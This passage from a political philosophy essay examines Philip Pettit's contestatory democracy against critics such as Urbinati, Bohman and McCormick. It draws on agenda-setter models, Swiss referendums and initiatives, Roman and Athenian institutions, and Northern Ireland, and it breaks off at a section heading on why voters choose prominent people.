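Pettit's challengers are better placed than these voters in one respect, because they can get a decision amended. This power works well against officials who overreach. If a tribunal can cut 8 to 4, officials who want 10 will still make a proposal, since they prefer 4 to nothing. But the same power gives officials who want little a reason to propose nothing. An official whose ideal is below 2 is closer to 0 than to 4, so if she expects the tribunal to raise her modest proposal to 4, she will do best not to make one.

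Pettit's forums also decide on reasons, whereas the model's voters only compare how far each option is from the one they prefer. To win before a tribunal, a citizen who prefers 4 has to argue that public reasons do not support 8. Under a test as tolerant as Hickey's, with its twenty acceptable ways of regulating religious dress, 8 may well survive. A stricter test would help her. When a court asks whether a measure is necessary, as the Strasbourg court did over the ban on gay people in the armed forces, a challenger can point out that 4 was available and ask why nobody offered it. She still can't put 4 to a vote, but officials who rely on an artificial choice between 8 and nothing will have trouble defending it in public. Deciding on reasons can also work against the median citizen, because a minority with a good argument may defeat a policy that most people want.

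Elections matter more than either of these. Pettit expects them to move officials towards 4 before anyone brings a challenge. The standard theory that Romer and Rosenthal start from supports this, since it holds that when two candidates compete for office on a single issue, each does best by offering what the median voter wants. The officials' advantage comes from having no competitor, so an opposition party that promises 4 removes it. The objection therefore counts heavily against contestation on its own, but much less against contestatory democracy, which also relies on elections.

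How much it matters that people can object but not propose depends on how well elections put proposals on the agenda. A voter picks one party for all its policies, so a party that is popular on schools can leave housing policy unchanged. Romer and Rosenthal doubt that electing a school board would solve the problem in the towns they studied, because a campaign takes time and money, and the people willing to run may all want high spending. On some questions, every serious party may want no change. Parties that gain from the existing voting system, for example, share an interest in keeping its reform off the agenda, and an opposition that hopes to govern under the same rules has little reason to propose it.

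### Involvement and initiative

Patchen Markell argues that better elections and courts would not be enough. In *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination* (2008), he distinguishes two ways people's agency can suffer. They may lose control because someone else has arbitrary power over them, which Pettit calls domination. They may also lose involvement because matters that concern them go forward without their taking part. Markell calls this usurpation and argues that someone can suffer it without being dominated.

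In a hypothetical company town, managers run the schools, clinics and buses. An independent board overturns any decision that serves the company at the residents' expense, and the residents know how to use it. They don't live at the managers' mercy, but nobody has ever asked them what sort of town they want to live in, and they have no opportunity to say.

Pettit would reply that the town fails his test too, because it has no elections. This reply works better against the example than against the argument, because if the residents could vote every four years between two teams of managers, they would be more involved than before, but perhaps still not very much. He could also grant that involvement is good but deny that freedom requires it. Markell's title leaves room for this, since it calls non-domination insufficient, not mistaken. But the concession would create a problem for Pettit, because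 he uses non-domination to explain what makes a state legitimate. If usurpation wrongs people as well, a state could pass his test and still wrong its citizens. Markell's argument also faces a difficulty. Nobody can take part in every decision that concerns her, so he needs a way to distinguish a harmful loss of involvement from the ordinary relief of leaving some decisions, such as the bus timetable, to somebody else.

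James Bohman connects the power to initiate more closely with non-domination. *Democratizing the Transnational Polity* (Bohman 2007) discusses the European Union, where citizens are unusually far removed from decisions. Bohman thinks of democracy as a set of institutions through which citizens can form and change the terms of their common life, including the terms of democracy itself. This requires what he calls a democratic minimum, citizens' effective capacity to initiate deliberation. *Agency, political economy, and the transnational democratic ideal*, a 2010 commentary on his later book, describes the minimum as combining freedom from domination with the freedom to initiate and engage in effective deliberation.

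His reason is that institutions can be too undemocratic to propose their own reform. If only insiders can question how an institution works, outsiders have to wait for them to do so, and the insiders may be the problem. An institution can also outlive the public it was built for, so that its procedures fit disputes that no longer matter much and have no place for the ones that do. Bohman accepts that citizens have a "contestatory sovereignty" alongside their electoral one, and cites Pettit's distinction between author and editor. But he observes that publics do not rule merely by challenging authority, and that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have no mechanism through which a public could influence their agendas.

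The power to initiate deliberation is still much weaker than agenda power. Since 2012 a million EU citizens have been able to ask the European Commission, which has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, to propose one. The Commission has to answer but may refuse. When it refused a petition against funding research that destroys human embryos, the organisers went to court, where the judges checked only for manifest errors and upheld the refusal. In the model's terms, officials who want 0 can receive the petition, reply to it and stay at 0. They do have to give reasons, which critics can attack in the next campaign. In *From Self-Legislation to Self-Determination* Bohman places the minimum in a democracy of many overlapping constituencies, which makes it harder still to say who could turn a deliberation into a law.

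### Influence and control

A power to propose can also be worth less than it seems, because it may give people influence without control. Pettit distinguishes the two in *Three Conceptions of Democratic Control* (2008), and the legal scholar John Danaher illustrates the distinction in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A man who stands in the road waving his arms influences the traffic, since drivers brake and swerve, but he cannot control where it goes unless they recognise his signals and his authority. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba quotes Pettit's later definition of control, which requires having some influence over a process and using it to give the process a relevant direction, so that the influence makes "a designed difference."

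On this definition, a citizen may have no real control even if she makes proposals, because they may all fail or be changed beyond recognition in parliament. Another citizen who never proposes anything may share in real control if officials keep adjusting their plans to what people like her will accept. Pettit can therefore say that it doesn't much matter who makes the first proposal.

The setter model provides a test of this. When citizens have only a veto, the result still responds to their wishes. If the median citizen comes to want 3 instead of 4, the most the officials can get falls from 8 to 6. Pettit's inhibitory control relies on this kind of dependence. But the resulting policy is worth no more to her than having no policy. So dependence on people's views is enough for control only if it also brings the result near something they have reason to want. When the officials want 0, the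 result doesn't depend on the median citizen's views at all.

A related objection concerns assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, which could take over making proposals. Pettit counts such an assembly as a form of popular control, because people set it up to reflect what they want and would otherwise have set it up differently. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, *democracy setup and control* (2007), objects that setting up a body differs from controlling its decisions, since the population has no further influence on the assembly once it is at work. The distinction seems right, and it applies equally to the appointed commissions that Pettit favours.

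Pettit (2012) sets a higher standard in *On the People's Terms*, where he argues that state coercion does not dominate people if their control over those in power is equally shared, unconditioned and efficacious. Control is equally shared when every citizen has the same access to influence. It is unconditioned when it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else, and efficacious when its results pass the tough luck test. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he considers other ways of basing a state's legitimacy on the will of its people and concludes that only control ensures that individuals are not dominated.

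The demand for unconditioned control is hard to reconcile with a government's power to keep a question off the agenda. Citizens can then influence the question only if officials choose to open it, which looks very like dependence on goodwill. Pettit has to reply that officials who stay silent will lose votes or face protests. He also thinks that, over long periods, the norms of public argument make some policies indefensible and others hard to resist. This may be true, but a policy that arrives in thirty years does little for someone who needs it now.

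Dzoba accepts Pettit's theory but argues that the institutions do not live up to it. Pettit has said that he is less committed to his model of government than to the theory behind it, so the objection targets the part of his view he holds less firmly. According to Dzoba, Pettit seeks equal influence among citizens but overlooks the difference in influence between citizens and legislators. He also neglects his own principle that the protection a person's power gives her depends on how much power the other side has, which Dzoba calls the axiom of positionality. A legislator can vote on every bill, while a voter has to wait for the next election. Dzoba would avoid certain electoral systems, lower the social and economic barriers to office, and give ordinary citizens resources to check officials and affect legislation more directly.

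The weak point in Dzoba's case is that voters only lend legislators their extra power. If voters can easily take it back, the inequality need not trouble a republican, just as Andrea was not troubled by Bob having the key to her drinks cupboard. Dzoba needs to show that elections do not give voters enough control over legislators, and his argument is strongest on questions where all the likely winners agree with each other but disagree with the public.

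Giving the people more power to act together brings a danger that republicans have to take seriously. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit answer Thomas Simpson, who argues that republicans cannot have both of the things they want, which are robust legal protection for each individual and a people that works as a team to control the state that makes the law. On his argument, a team strong enough to control the state could dominate any individual in it. Pettit's general view of control suggests a way to avoid this conflict, because on that view control comes from many people voting and complaining separately, so they need not form a team.

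People who are too scattered to gang up on anyone may also be too scattered to write a law. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett's *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (2019) examines this connection. What a large group can do depends on whether its members can coordinate, and objecting takes far less coordination than proposing. One trader can appeal against a street closure. People who find a plan too timid can join those who find it too radical in voting it down, but the two camps could never draft a replacement together. This is a respectable reason for Pettit to give individuals the role of editor and leave authorship to parties. It also means that where citizens have a right to propose laws, organised groups will make most of the proposals.

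### Two Swiss instruments

Switzerland gives citizens both powers and lets them use each separately. With the optional referendum, they can force a vote on a law parliament has passed. With the popular initiative, they can propose a constitutional amendment and have the country vote on it, even if parliament opposes it.

| | Optional referendum | Popular initiative |
|---|---|---|
| What citizens can do | Stop a new law | Propose a constitutional amendment |
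| Signatures required | 50,000 in 100 days | 100,000 in 18 months |
| Needed to win the vote | A majority of voters against the law | A majority of voters and of cantons in favour |

The Swiss use these rights often. The electorate went to the ballot box 330 times between 1848 and April 2026, often to answer several questions at once, according to the Swiss government's *Popular votes*. *World of Referendums*, from the ZDA research centre in Aarau, counts around 700 national referendums since 1793, including votes on amendments and treaties that parliament must submit to the people. Voters have rejected around two-fifths of the roughly 200 laws that opponents have challenged by optional referendum. By the end of 2025, they had accepted only 26 of more than 220 popular initiatives, or about one in nine.

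Recent votes follow the pattern. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss popular votes, records that an initiative for an economy within planetary boundaries failed in February 2025 with 30.16 per cent of the vote. In November 2024, a law on health-care financing survived a referendum with 53.31 per cent in favour. On the same day, voters rejected a law that would have made it easier for landlords to end a lease.

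These figures do not show that objecting is the stronger power. Opponents challenge only a small fraction of the laws they could, presumably the ones they think they can defeat, and they need only a majority of voters to do so. *List of Swiss federal referendums* explains that an initiative needs a majority of both voters and cantons because it changes the constitution. Initiatives also tend to come from people who have failed to persuade parliament, often because the public isn't persuaded either.

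A few of the 26 made changes that objections could not have produced. Until 1919 Switzerland elected its National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, by a majority system that favoured the governing Free Democrats. They had no reason to propose anything else, and there was no new law for their opponents to challenge. Supporters of proportional representation launched initiatives, lost in 1900 and 1910, and won in 1918. At the next election the Free Democrats lost their majority. This is the case in which officials want 0, and the initiative let voters bypass them, although it took nearly twenty years.

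Swiss citizens have even used the initiative to restore the referendum. In the 1930s and 1940s parliament regularly declared its decrees urgent, which exempted them from referendum. Citizens therefore could not use a referendum to challenge the practice. They used an initiative instead, and won in 1949 with just under 51 per cent of the vote. Pettit wants people's power to contest to be independent of the government's goodwill, and in this case that independence depended on their power to propose.

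The threat of a vote also restrains governments. Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the optional referendum had changed how the Swiss make laws, because governments learned to consult any organisation that could collect enough signatures to force a vote, and to do so before a bill reached parliament. This is Pettit's inhibitory control on a national scale, but it favours groups large or rich enough to make the threat credible. Lars Feld and John Matsusaka (2003), in *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, compared cantons that must hold a vote on large new spending projects with cantons that need not, and found that the requirement cut spending by about 19 per cent in the median canton. A veto seems to restrain officials who would like to spend more, although this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the thrift of the voters who keep it.

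Initiatives can also work through parliament, which may respond with a counter-proposal. SwissCommunity's *Votes and elections* lists a ballot on which an initiative to protect cash appeared beside parliament's own version. Voters may approve both and then say which they prefer. The counter-proposal matters because a group that launches an initiative becomes an agenda setter itself, as Romer and Rosenthal noticed of California. If the group proposes 8 against a status quo of 0, voters again have only those two options, and a rival proposal of 4 gives them a third. The remedy for the officials' monopoly is competition between proposals, which transferring the monopoly to a campaign committee would not provide.

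Voters also need to know what they are voting on. In *Busy Voters*, Lupia (1992) models elections in which voters are unsure what the proposer wants, and asks when initiatives serve the majority and when they serve well-organised minorities. Credible endorsements help because a busy voter can follow a group whose aims she knows. The cost of getting on the ballot can also help, since someone who spends heavily to change the status quo probably wants a substantial change.

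Researchers disagree about whether the threat of an initiative makes American state legislators more responsive. Elisabeth Gerber (1996) compared state laws on parental consent for teenagers' abortions and found that they were closer to the median voter's view where citizens could launch initiatives. Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin (1996) looked at a wider range of policies and found no such effect. The threat may therefore make legislators more responsive on prominent moral questions but not across policy in general.

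Swiss experience gives some support to Pettit's worry that nobody has to make a series of referendums consistent. Voters approved the free movement of workers with the European Union in 2000 and confirmed it later. In 2014 a majority of 50.3 per cent accepted an initiative for immigration quotas that was hard to reconcile with free movement. Parliament resolved the conflict two years later with a law that gave some priority to jobseekers already in Switzerland but set no quotas. Supporters of the initiative felt cheated, since they had set the agenda for the vote but legislators had decided what the result would mean in practice.

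The power to propose can also be a power over minorities. In 2009 the government and parliament recommended that voters reject an initiative to ban the building of minarets, but 57.5 per cent accepted it. Swiss courts cannot strike down an article of the federal constitution, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights declared two complaints inadmissible because the ban did not directly affect the applicants. Swiss Muslims with citizenship were as free as anyone to collect 100,000 signatures for repeal, but they had no forum that would make the majority give its reasons.

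## Electoral authorship as a condition of liberty

Nadia Urbinati's main argument against Pettit rests on the vote, which almost every adult in a democracy has, while few people ever launch an initiative or take a minister to court. In *Competing for Liberty* (American Political Science Review, 2012), she argues that an equal right to take part in lawmaking, directly or through representatives, is part of what makes liberty secure. In his 1997 book, Pettit values democratic participation because it promotes non-domination, and he denies that it is a bedrock value. On his view, if some other arrangement protected people just as well, they would presumably lose no freedom by giving up the vote.

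Premises that Pettit accepts can lead to Urbinati's conclusion. Republicans look to law to free people from dependence on anyone's goodwill. But someone has to make the law, and whoever makes it can repeal it. If one group has less say in lawmaking than another, its legal protection may last only as long as the other group allows. A constitution that is hard to amend makes repeal harder, but then judges decide what the constitution means, and the weaker group has no more say over them.

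British women were in this position in the nineteenth century. The Contagious Diseases Acts, the first passed in 1864, allowed police in certain garrison towns to force women they suspected of prostitution to undergo medical examinations. Josephine Butler and other campaigners fought the Acts with petitions and public meetings from 1869 until Parliament repealed them in 1886. Pettit could fairly claim this as a success for contestation. Urbinati could answer that women spent about seventeen years persuading men who did not need their votes, and that the next parliament, also elected without women's votes, was free to bring the Acts back.

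### Equal protection and an equal share

Urbinati contrasts Roman and Athenian ideas of liberty. Roman *aequa libertas*, or equal liberty, meant that the law protected every citizen, whatever his rank. If a magistrate threatened to flog him, he could appeal to the people or call on a tribune for help, but equal liberty did not entitle him to as much say in government as a senator. The Athenian ideal of *isonomia* was an equal share in political power.

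Rome's centuriate assembly, which elected the consuls, divided citizens into 193 groups called centuries, largely according to wealth, and each century cast one vote. In the historian Livy's account, the cavalry had eighteen centuries and the richest class of infantry had eighty. These 98 centuries voted first and formed a majority, so if they agreed, the voting could end before any poorer citizen had taken part. Citizens with almost no property shared a single century, however many of them there were. A later reform took some centuries away from the richest class but still weighted votes by wealth.

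| | Rome's centuriate assembly | The Athenian assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Who could speak | Magistrates and the people they invited, at a meeting before the vote | Any citizen who wished to |
| What citizens could do with a proposal | Accept or reject it | Accept, reject or amend it |
| What counted as one vote | The majority within a century | One citizen's raised hand |

In *On the Republic*, Cicero approves of the Roman voting system and credits King Servius Tullius with designing the centuries so that the greatest number would not have the greatest power. One of his speakers complains that democratic equality is unfair because it recognises no degrees of rank. A Roman could therefore be free, in Cicero's sense, even if his vote had almost no weight.

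Looking only at the centuriate assembly exaggerates the contrast. By the late Republic, another assembly, organised by tribe instead of wealth, passed most of Rome's laws. The historian Fergus Millar considered Rome partly democratic because of this assembly's power. But its members voted in groups and only on proposals that magistrates put to them, much like the residents in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who could only accept or reject a proposed budget. Athens had worse exclusions, since women, slaves and resident foreigners had no share in power. But Athenian citizens could do more than vote. Any of them could prosecute the proposer of an unlawful decree before a large jury chosen by lot, which could annul the decree. *Isonomia* thus left plenty of room for contestation, with ordinary citizens judging the challenges.

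### A tradition with two opponents

Republicans usually tell the history of their idea of liberty as a struggle against kings. Urbinati argues that they defined it against democracy as well. They wanted to call citizens free without granting them an equal share in *imperium*, the power to command. Defining liberty as protection suited this purpose because it gave ordinary people a reason to value the republic, and the upper ranks a reason to regard any further demand from them as a threat to it.

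Several republican writers were wary of giving popular assemblies too much power. Cicero told a Roman jury in 59 BC that the excessive liberty of its assemblies had ruined ancient Greece. James Harrington compared politics to two girls sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. In his republic, the senate would debate and make proposals, and the people's assembly would vote on them without debating. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that the total exclusion of the people "in their collective capacity" distinguished the American governments from ancient ones. Machiavelli fits this pattern less well, since he thought a people wiser and more constant than a prince.

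Even a unanimous tradition would not settle the dispute, because Pettit can keep his predecessors' idea of freedom and drop their prejudices. Unlike them, he supports universal and equal suffrage. The history does show that people can have equal protection without an equal share in lawmaking, and that many intelligent people have thought such protection was enough for liberty. Pettit therefore needs to explain why a republic with excellent courts and unequal votes would be unfree, and until 2012 he gave Urbinati reason to doubt that he could.

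### Will and opinion

Urbinati's own theory, which she presents most fully in *Democracy Disfigured* (2014), describes democracy as a diarchy, a system with two ruling powers. The first is will, which consists of citizens' votes and the binding decisions of the institutions they elect. The second is opinion, the public debate in which people form their views and criticise those in office. Bíba (2024), in *Democracy and Opinion*, a special journal issue on her work, traces both to Athens, where citizens had an equal right to speak and vote in the assembly. Urbinati insists that will and opinion "are different and should remain distinct", although they must constantly communicate.

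Suppose parliament raises bus fares, and after a year of complaints, most of the public thinks it was a mistake. The increase remains law until parliament changes it, but members who want to keep their seats now have a reason to reconsider, and the opposition has a reason to promise lower fares. If public opinion could repeal the increase by itself, power would go to whoever shouted loudest or owned the most newspapers. But citizens would rule only on election day if their opinion had no effect.

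The theory explains why Urbinati objects to populism as well as to "unpolitical democracy", which turns debate into a search for the right answer. Populist leaders make the opposite mistake when they claim that their supporters' opinion is already the will of the whole people. She also criticises plebiscitary democracy, in which citizens become an audience that watches leaders and applauds or boos.

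Opinion resembles Pettit's contestation, but it has no formal power to get a decision rejected. A trader who appeals against a street closure needs to convince a tribunal, while one who opposes it in public debate needs to convince other citizens, who then need to make the council listen. Urbinati does not want to abolish tribunals, but she would not treat winning before one as a substitute for an equal say in who makes the rules.

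Maria Paula Saffon and Urbinati defend that equal say in *Procedural Democracy, the Bulwark of Equal Liberty* (2013). They start from the fact that people disagree about what justice and the common good require. Anyone who proposes to judge democracy by its results has to say who will judge them, and that person's opinion will then count for more than other people's. Equal voting avoids this because it lets citizens settle a disagreement without first deciding whose judgment is better. Joseph Schumpeter and later minimalists defended democracy as a procedure too, mainly because competitive elections stop anyone from monopolising power or let people settle conflicts without violence. Saffon and Urbinati also value the procedure because it gives everyone the same political liberty.

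They draw on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who argued that majority rule lets as many people as possible live under laws they agree with. If 60 citizens out of 100 want to change a law, a simple majority rule gives those 60 what they want, while a two-thirds requirement keeps the old law and satisfies only the other 40. In 1952 the economist Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that ignores who cast which vote, favours neither option in advance, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. Kelsen's argument doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and May's covers only rules that leave nothing to chance, but together they explain why someone who cares about equal liberty would start with majority rule.

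Saffon and Urbinati think there are limits on what a majority may do. Votes are equal only if people are free to speak, organise and campaign, so a majority that takes these rights away from its opponents destroys the procedure that entitles it to rule. In their view, some of the most important rights are therefore part of democracy itself, although this leaves open who should enforce them. Pettit's supporters sometimes assume instead that rights need a guardian outside democracy.

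### Why authorship can be indirect

Athenians filled most public offices by lot, and Aristotle associated elections with oligarchy. Urbinati therefore cannot argue directly from *isonomia* to a modern parliament. Voters who merely choose their rulers may have an equal say in that choice without taking any part in ruling.

Urbinati answers that elections begin representation but do not complete it. Candidates offer voters a view of what the country needs, voters choose between these views as well as between candidates, and parties go on defending and revising the views after the election. In her postscript to Bíba's collection, she replies to Madison that the people only appear to be excluded from lawmaking, because the disagreements that divide society also divide the assembly. A voter whose party lost the election still has members in parliament who speak for her, vote on every bill and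 may form the next government.

For the same reason, she rejects the view that direct democracy is the ideal and representation a compromise for large countries. A referendum makes the current majority's view law and leaves the losing side with nothing to do until the next vote. Parliamentary decisions take months or years, during which people on both sides can change their minds. Urbinati (2015), in *An answer to my critics*, quotes Fisher Ames, a supporter of the American Constitution, who said that "the representation of the people is something more than the people". Ames thought representation kept citizens from deciding by surprise or voting for their own benefit. His second reason is close to Pettit's maxim that nobody should be judge in their own cause, but Ames applied it to voters and trusted elected representatives to judge.

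Bíba adds that representatives partly create the groups they represent. Tenants in different cities may have similar complaints for years without seeing themselves as a group with a common interest, until a party or campaign speaks for them as tenants. This makes citizens' authorship less direct, since the tenants did not write their own programme. It also gives politicians a chance to manipulate them. Bíba thinks Urbinati can handle this danger better than other theorists who share this view of representation, because she requires procedures that let people question those who claim to speak for them.

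Pavel Barša, writing in the same issue, thinks Urbinati trusts parties too much. He accepts that a leader who claims to embody the people can threaten democracy, but argues that party oligarchies can be just as dangerous and that each may keep the other in check. His examples include the Czech Republic, where Andrej Babiš's movement governed for years and the constitutional system survived undamaged. One country is weak evidence that populists are a useful check on parties. But if a few party officials decide which programmes voters can choose between, equal votes give citizens much less authorship than she describes.

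Lotteries are a harder case for Urbinati because Athens used them and an assembly chosen by lot gives everyone the same chance of making law. She objects to using such an assembly as a legislature because it would erode the people's power of will. Most citizens would have no part in choosing its members and could not remove them. Kateřina Labutta Kubíková replies in Bíba's collection that Urbinati overlooks assemblies that would only advise elected bodies. The reply is fair, but it does little to weaken Urbinati's argument, because on her own theory an advisory assembly would belong to opinion and leave citizens' votes untouched.

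In *Elected Monarchs?*, the legal philosopher Brian Flanagan presents a dilemma for anyone who defends democracy purely as an equal procedure. If political equality means an equal say over the text of the law, a robust representative democracy fails, because only legislators vote on the text. If, following the political scientist Robert Dahl, it means an equal say in choosing the procedure for making decisions, citizens with equal votes could hand all decisions to an elected dictator, and the result would still count as democratic.

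Urbinati can exclude a dictator who silences critics or cancels elections. It is harder for her to exclude one who tolerates a free press and faces the voters every four years, but makes all the laws himself in between. Under such a ruler, unlike in a parliament, voters who lost have no representative taking part in lawmaking. Urbinati can therefore insist that the body that makes law must itself contain the main disagreements among citizens. This requirement is sensible, but equal voting does not entail it, and a British prime minister with a large and obedient majority comes close to breaking it.

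### The citizen who loses the vote

In Herodotus's *Histories*, seven Persian nobles who have overthrown a usurper debate how to govern Persia. Otanes argues for *isonomia*, but the others choose monarchy. He then offers not to compete for the throne on condition that neither he nor his descendants will ever be subject to the king, and the others agree. A modern citizen who loses a vote can't make such a bargain. She has to obey a law she opposed, so it seems odd to call her its author.

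An outvoted citizen is not an author of the law in the ordinary sense of the word. Urbinati doesn't need to claim otherwise, because she rejects the idea that the people have a single will that every citizen secretly shares. Pettit's argument that majorities can contradict themselves therefore damages her theory less than it would damage Rousseau's. In her 2024 postscript, she describes political freedom as a lasting tension between the ideal of giving oneself laws and the fact of obeying laws one did not directly make. She thinks this freedom is secure as long as supporters and opponents of a decision can both take part in making it and the decision remains open to change.

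The outvoted citizen still shares in a continuing power to make and unmake laws. She had the same vote as everyone else, nobody could overrule her because of who she was, and she can keep trying to change the law. This protects her against domination. It also brings Urbinati nearer to Pettit, since the protection comes largely from the loser's freedom to go on challenging the law. But Pettit would let the loser win by persuading a court that the law lacks public reasons, whereas Urbinati wants her to win by persuading enough other citizens.

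The chance to win a later vote is not much use when the damage is permanent. In 1957 the British Parliament allowed Liverpool to build a reservoir in the Tryweryn valley in north Wales, although nearly all Welsh MPs opposed it. The water covered the village of Capel Celyn in 1965. Its people had the same right to vote as anyone else, and Parliament could in theory have repealed the law the following year, but no later majority could give them back their village. Decisions like this require not only equal votes but also procedures that force the majority to stop and listen before it acts, such as a public inquiry or a court hearing.

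*Proceduralismo, criteri epistemici e controllo popolare*, an article in Italian about Urbinati's diarchy, argues that Urbinati, worried about experts and populists, gives too small a role to popular control and to standards for judging whether decisions are correct. It holds that the idea of political liberty requires both. The villagers' complaint supports the point about standards, since they said that the decision was wrong, not merely that they had lost a vote. Urbinati can accept that citizens constantly argue about right and wrong, because that is what opinion is for. She resists giving anyone the authority to enforce the correct answer against the voters, but the article's point about standards does not require that.

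### Permanent minorities

The promise that losers can win next time depends on majorities changing. The Ulster Unionist Party governed Northern Ireland without interruption from 1921 to 1972. Nationalists, who came mostly from the Catholic third of the population, were in opposition throughout, and the only law they are known to have initiated was one protecting wild birds.

Saffon and Urbinati could object that these elections were far from equal. The government abolished proportional representation for the regional parliament in 1929, local voting rights depended on property, and some council boundaries kept unionists in control of mainly nationalist towns. Correcting this would have helped a great deal in places like Derry. But with fair elections and the same loyalties, nationalists would still have won only about a third of the seats in parliament and could have been outvoted every time.

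Treating voters equally does not by itself require majority rule. Ben Saunders (2010) has defended lottery voting, in which everyone votes and officials draw one ballot at random to decide the question. Each vote has the same chance of being decisive, and a view held by a third of voters wins about a third of the time. Few people would want to make tax law this way, because policy could swing wildly and a tiny group of extremists would occasionally get its wish. But defenders of majority rule still need a reason beyond equality, and Saffon and Urbinati might say that it rewards people for winning allies, whereas a lottery gives them less reason to persuade anyone. This argument is good where people change sides from issue to issue but weak where religion decides most votes in advance.

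The rights that Saffon and Urbinati build into democracy also protect a minority's political activity better than the rest of its life. Their rules would forbid a majority to ban a party but not to ban minarets, as the Swiss did, because that ban leaves everyone's vote intact. Saffon and Urbinati could widen the list of rights to cover religion, language and land, but each addition would be harder to derive from the equality of votes, and somebody would have to decide which additions were justified.

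Urbinati says that a regime that infringes basic political rights and prevents new majorities from forming is not a democracy, so she calls "illiberal democracy" a contradiction in terms. Milan Znoj, a contributor to Bíba's collection, agrees that liberal and democratic principles belong together but wants to keep the phrase for regimes that weaken liberal rights step by step while still holding elections. The definition matters to minorities because people who are gradually losing their rights need to be able to say so while the regime is still democratic. A definition that applies only after democracy has ended would be of little use to them. Urbinati's account of disfigured democracies partly meets this need.

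In the late 1960s a civil rights movement in Northern Ireland demanded "one man, one vote", and under pressure from London the government extended the local franchise to all adults in 1969. Here contestation repaired the vote, the reverse of the Swiss case, in which an initiative restored the referendum. The Belfast Agreement of 1998 went much further by giving parties ministries in proportion to their seats and requiring support from both unionists and nationalists for some decisions. The minority gained a share in governing that neither a court nor an ordinary majority vote would have given it. But each side could also bring the government down, and between 2017 and 2024 Northern Ireland went about five years without a working one. Pettit has reason to dislike group vetoes, but he would need to show how courts and protest alone could have ended fifty years of one-party rule.

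### Whether Pettit has already conceded the point

Pettit's *On the People's Terms* came out in the same year as *Competing for Liberty*, so Urbinati was arguing against his earlier work. In the new book, Pettit holds that freedom from the state's domination consists partly in having equally shared control, which he had previously treated as one of several tools that might produce that freedom. On the general question of whether democracy is only a means to liberty, he has moved a long way towards Urbinati.

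Pettit can now condemn unequal votes in his own terms. At the British general election of 1945, a university graduate could vote once at home and again for a university's own MP, while a neighbour who had left school at fourteen had one vote. No appeal to a tribunal would have made up for this, because the law gave the graduate easier access to influence. Pettit and Urbinati would both object to such a system. Urbinati has also moved a little closer to Pettit, at least in her wording. Her 2024 postscript describes the ideal of autonomy at the foundation of democracy as "freedom as non-domination", Pettit's own phrase.

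Pettit and Urbinati still disagree about how much equal votes must decide. Suppose a parliament gives control of interest rates, sentencing and large hospital projects to three commissions, while every citizen keeps an equal vote and can challenge the commissioners. If the challenges work well and parliament can take its powers back, Pettit may be able to say that the people have as much control as before, only in a different form. Urbinati would reply that citizens now have an equal share in less lawmaking, and that more opportunities to complain can't compensate them for the authorship they have lost.

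Urbinati's position needs a limit, because every parliament delegates. No legislature sets the price of each train ticket, and voters do not lose their liberty when an official does it for them. Her theory does not define exactly how much delegation is too much, but it suggests testing whether elections can still change the main lines of policy. If voters elect a party that promised lighter sentences, they should get them unless that would violate someone's rights. A sentencing commission passes this test if it only advises, but not if it can resist several elected governments.

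Pettit's equal access to influence and Urbinati's equal opportunity to be heard are both demanding ideals. Ondřej Lánský, also writing in Bíba's collection, argues that democratic procedures do not reliably provide the social and economic means to fulfil them, so poor citizens can have an equal vote and still have almost no power. He thinks Urbinati sees media ownership as the main danger, and he expects her to answer that existing democracies have not applied their own procedures properly. In the postscript she goes beyond that answer. She writes that representation is democratically legitimate only if a society continually reproduces equal political power, and she allows the state to act against social inequality to achieve this. By that standard, a country can hold free elections and count every vote equally but still fail to give its citizens an equal share in making the law.

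## Wealth, elections and unequal political influence

Urbinati wants citizens to have equal votes and a more equal chance to make themselves heard. Plebeian critics doubt that this would be enough, because people who vote as equals may still choose the wealthy and prominent to govern them. The Roman historian Livy reports that when the plebeians demanded access to the consulship in 445 BC, the patricians instead offered them a new board of magistrates with the powers of consuls, open to both orders. Voters chose only patricians at the first election, and by his account more than forty years passed before they elected a plebeian. Machiavelli retells the story in his *Discourses on Livy* to praise the people's judgment. A plebeian critic would add that opening the office to plebeians had made little difference to who held it.

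Pettit has as much reason to worry about this as Urbinati does. He relies on elected parliaments to propose good policies and to control appointed bodies at a distance, so a bias in elections would affect much of his model.

### The few and the many

In the *Discourses*, Machiavelli divides the citizens of every republic into the *grandi*, or the great, who want to dominate, and the people, who mainly want not to be dominated. McCormick builds his theory in *Machiavellian Democracy* on this distinction. The *grandi* are whoever has great wealth and prominence at a given time, rather than a closed hereditary caste. In both Rome and Florence, newly rich commoners kept joining them.

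McCormick disputes the reading that Machiavelli's nobles chiefly wanted honour, citing Machiavelli's remark that the Roman nobles gave up offices to the plebs without much trouble but defended their property with the utmost obstinacy. After the tribune Tiberius Gracchus carried a law to redistribute public land, senators and their followers killed him. The plebs, by contrast, had responded to earlier oppression by peacefully walking out of the city. Machiavelli admits that ordinary people sometimes want to plunder the rich, but he blames the rich for using their wealth to mistreat others, which provokes a desire for revenge or for a share of that wealth.

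This last step makes the theory hard to test, because if every aggressive act by the people counts as a reaction to the great, no behaviour could show that the people also like to dominate. But the argument about institutions doesn't need this step, since the rich may be no crueller than anyone else and still have more to protect and more means of protecting it.

McCormick argues that older republics took this danger seriously and that modern constitutions do not. The framers of the US Constitution wanted to restrain officials and popular majorities, but they wrote no rule to stop rich citizens from filling most of the offices or controlling the poorer citizens who won office. The law treats a banker and a cleaner alike as voters and potential candidates, and ignores their difference in wealth.

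McCormick traces this model to Francesco Guicciardini, a younger contemporary of Machiavelli from a leading Florentine family. Guicciardini wanted ordinary citizens to choose which of the "best citizens" would hold office, but generally not to hold it themselves. In McCormick's view, modern representative government follows Guicciardini's model. Machiavelli's relative poverty and his father's debts kept him out of Florence's chief magistracies, and leading citizens blocked his appointment to the highest diplomatic posts.

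### Why voters choose people who stand out

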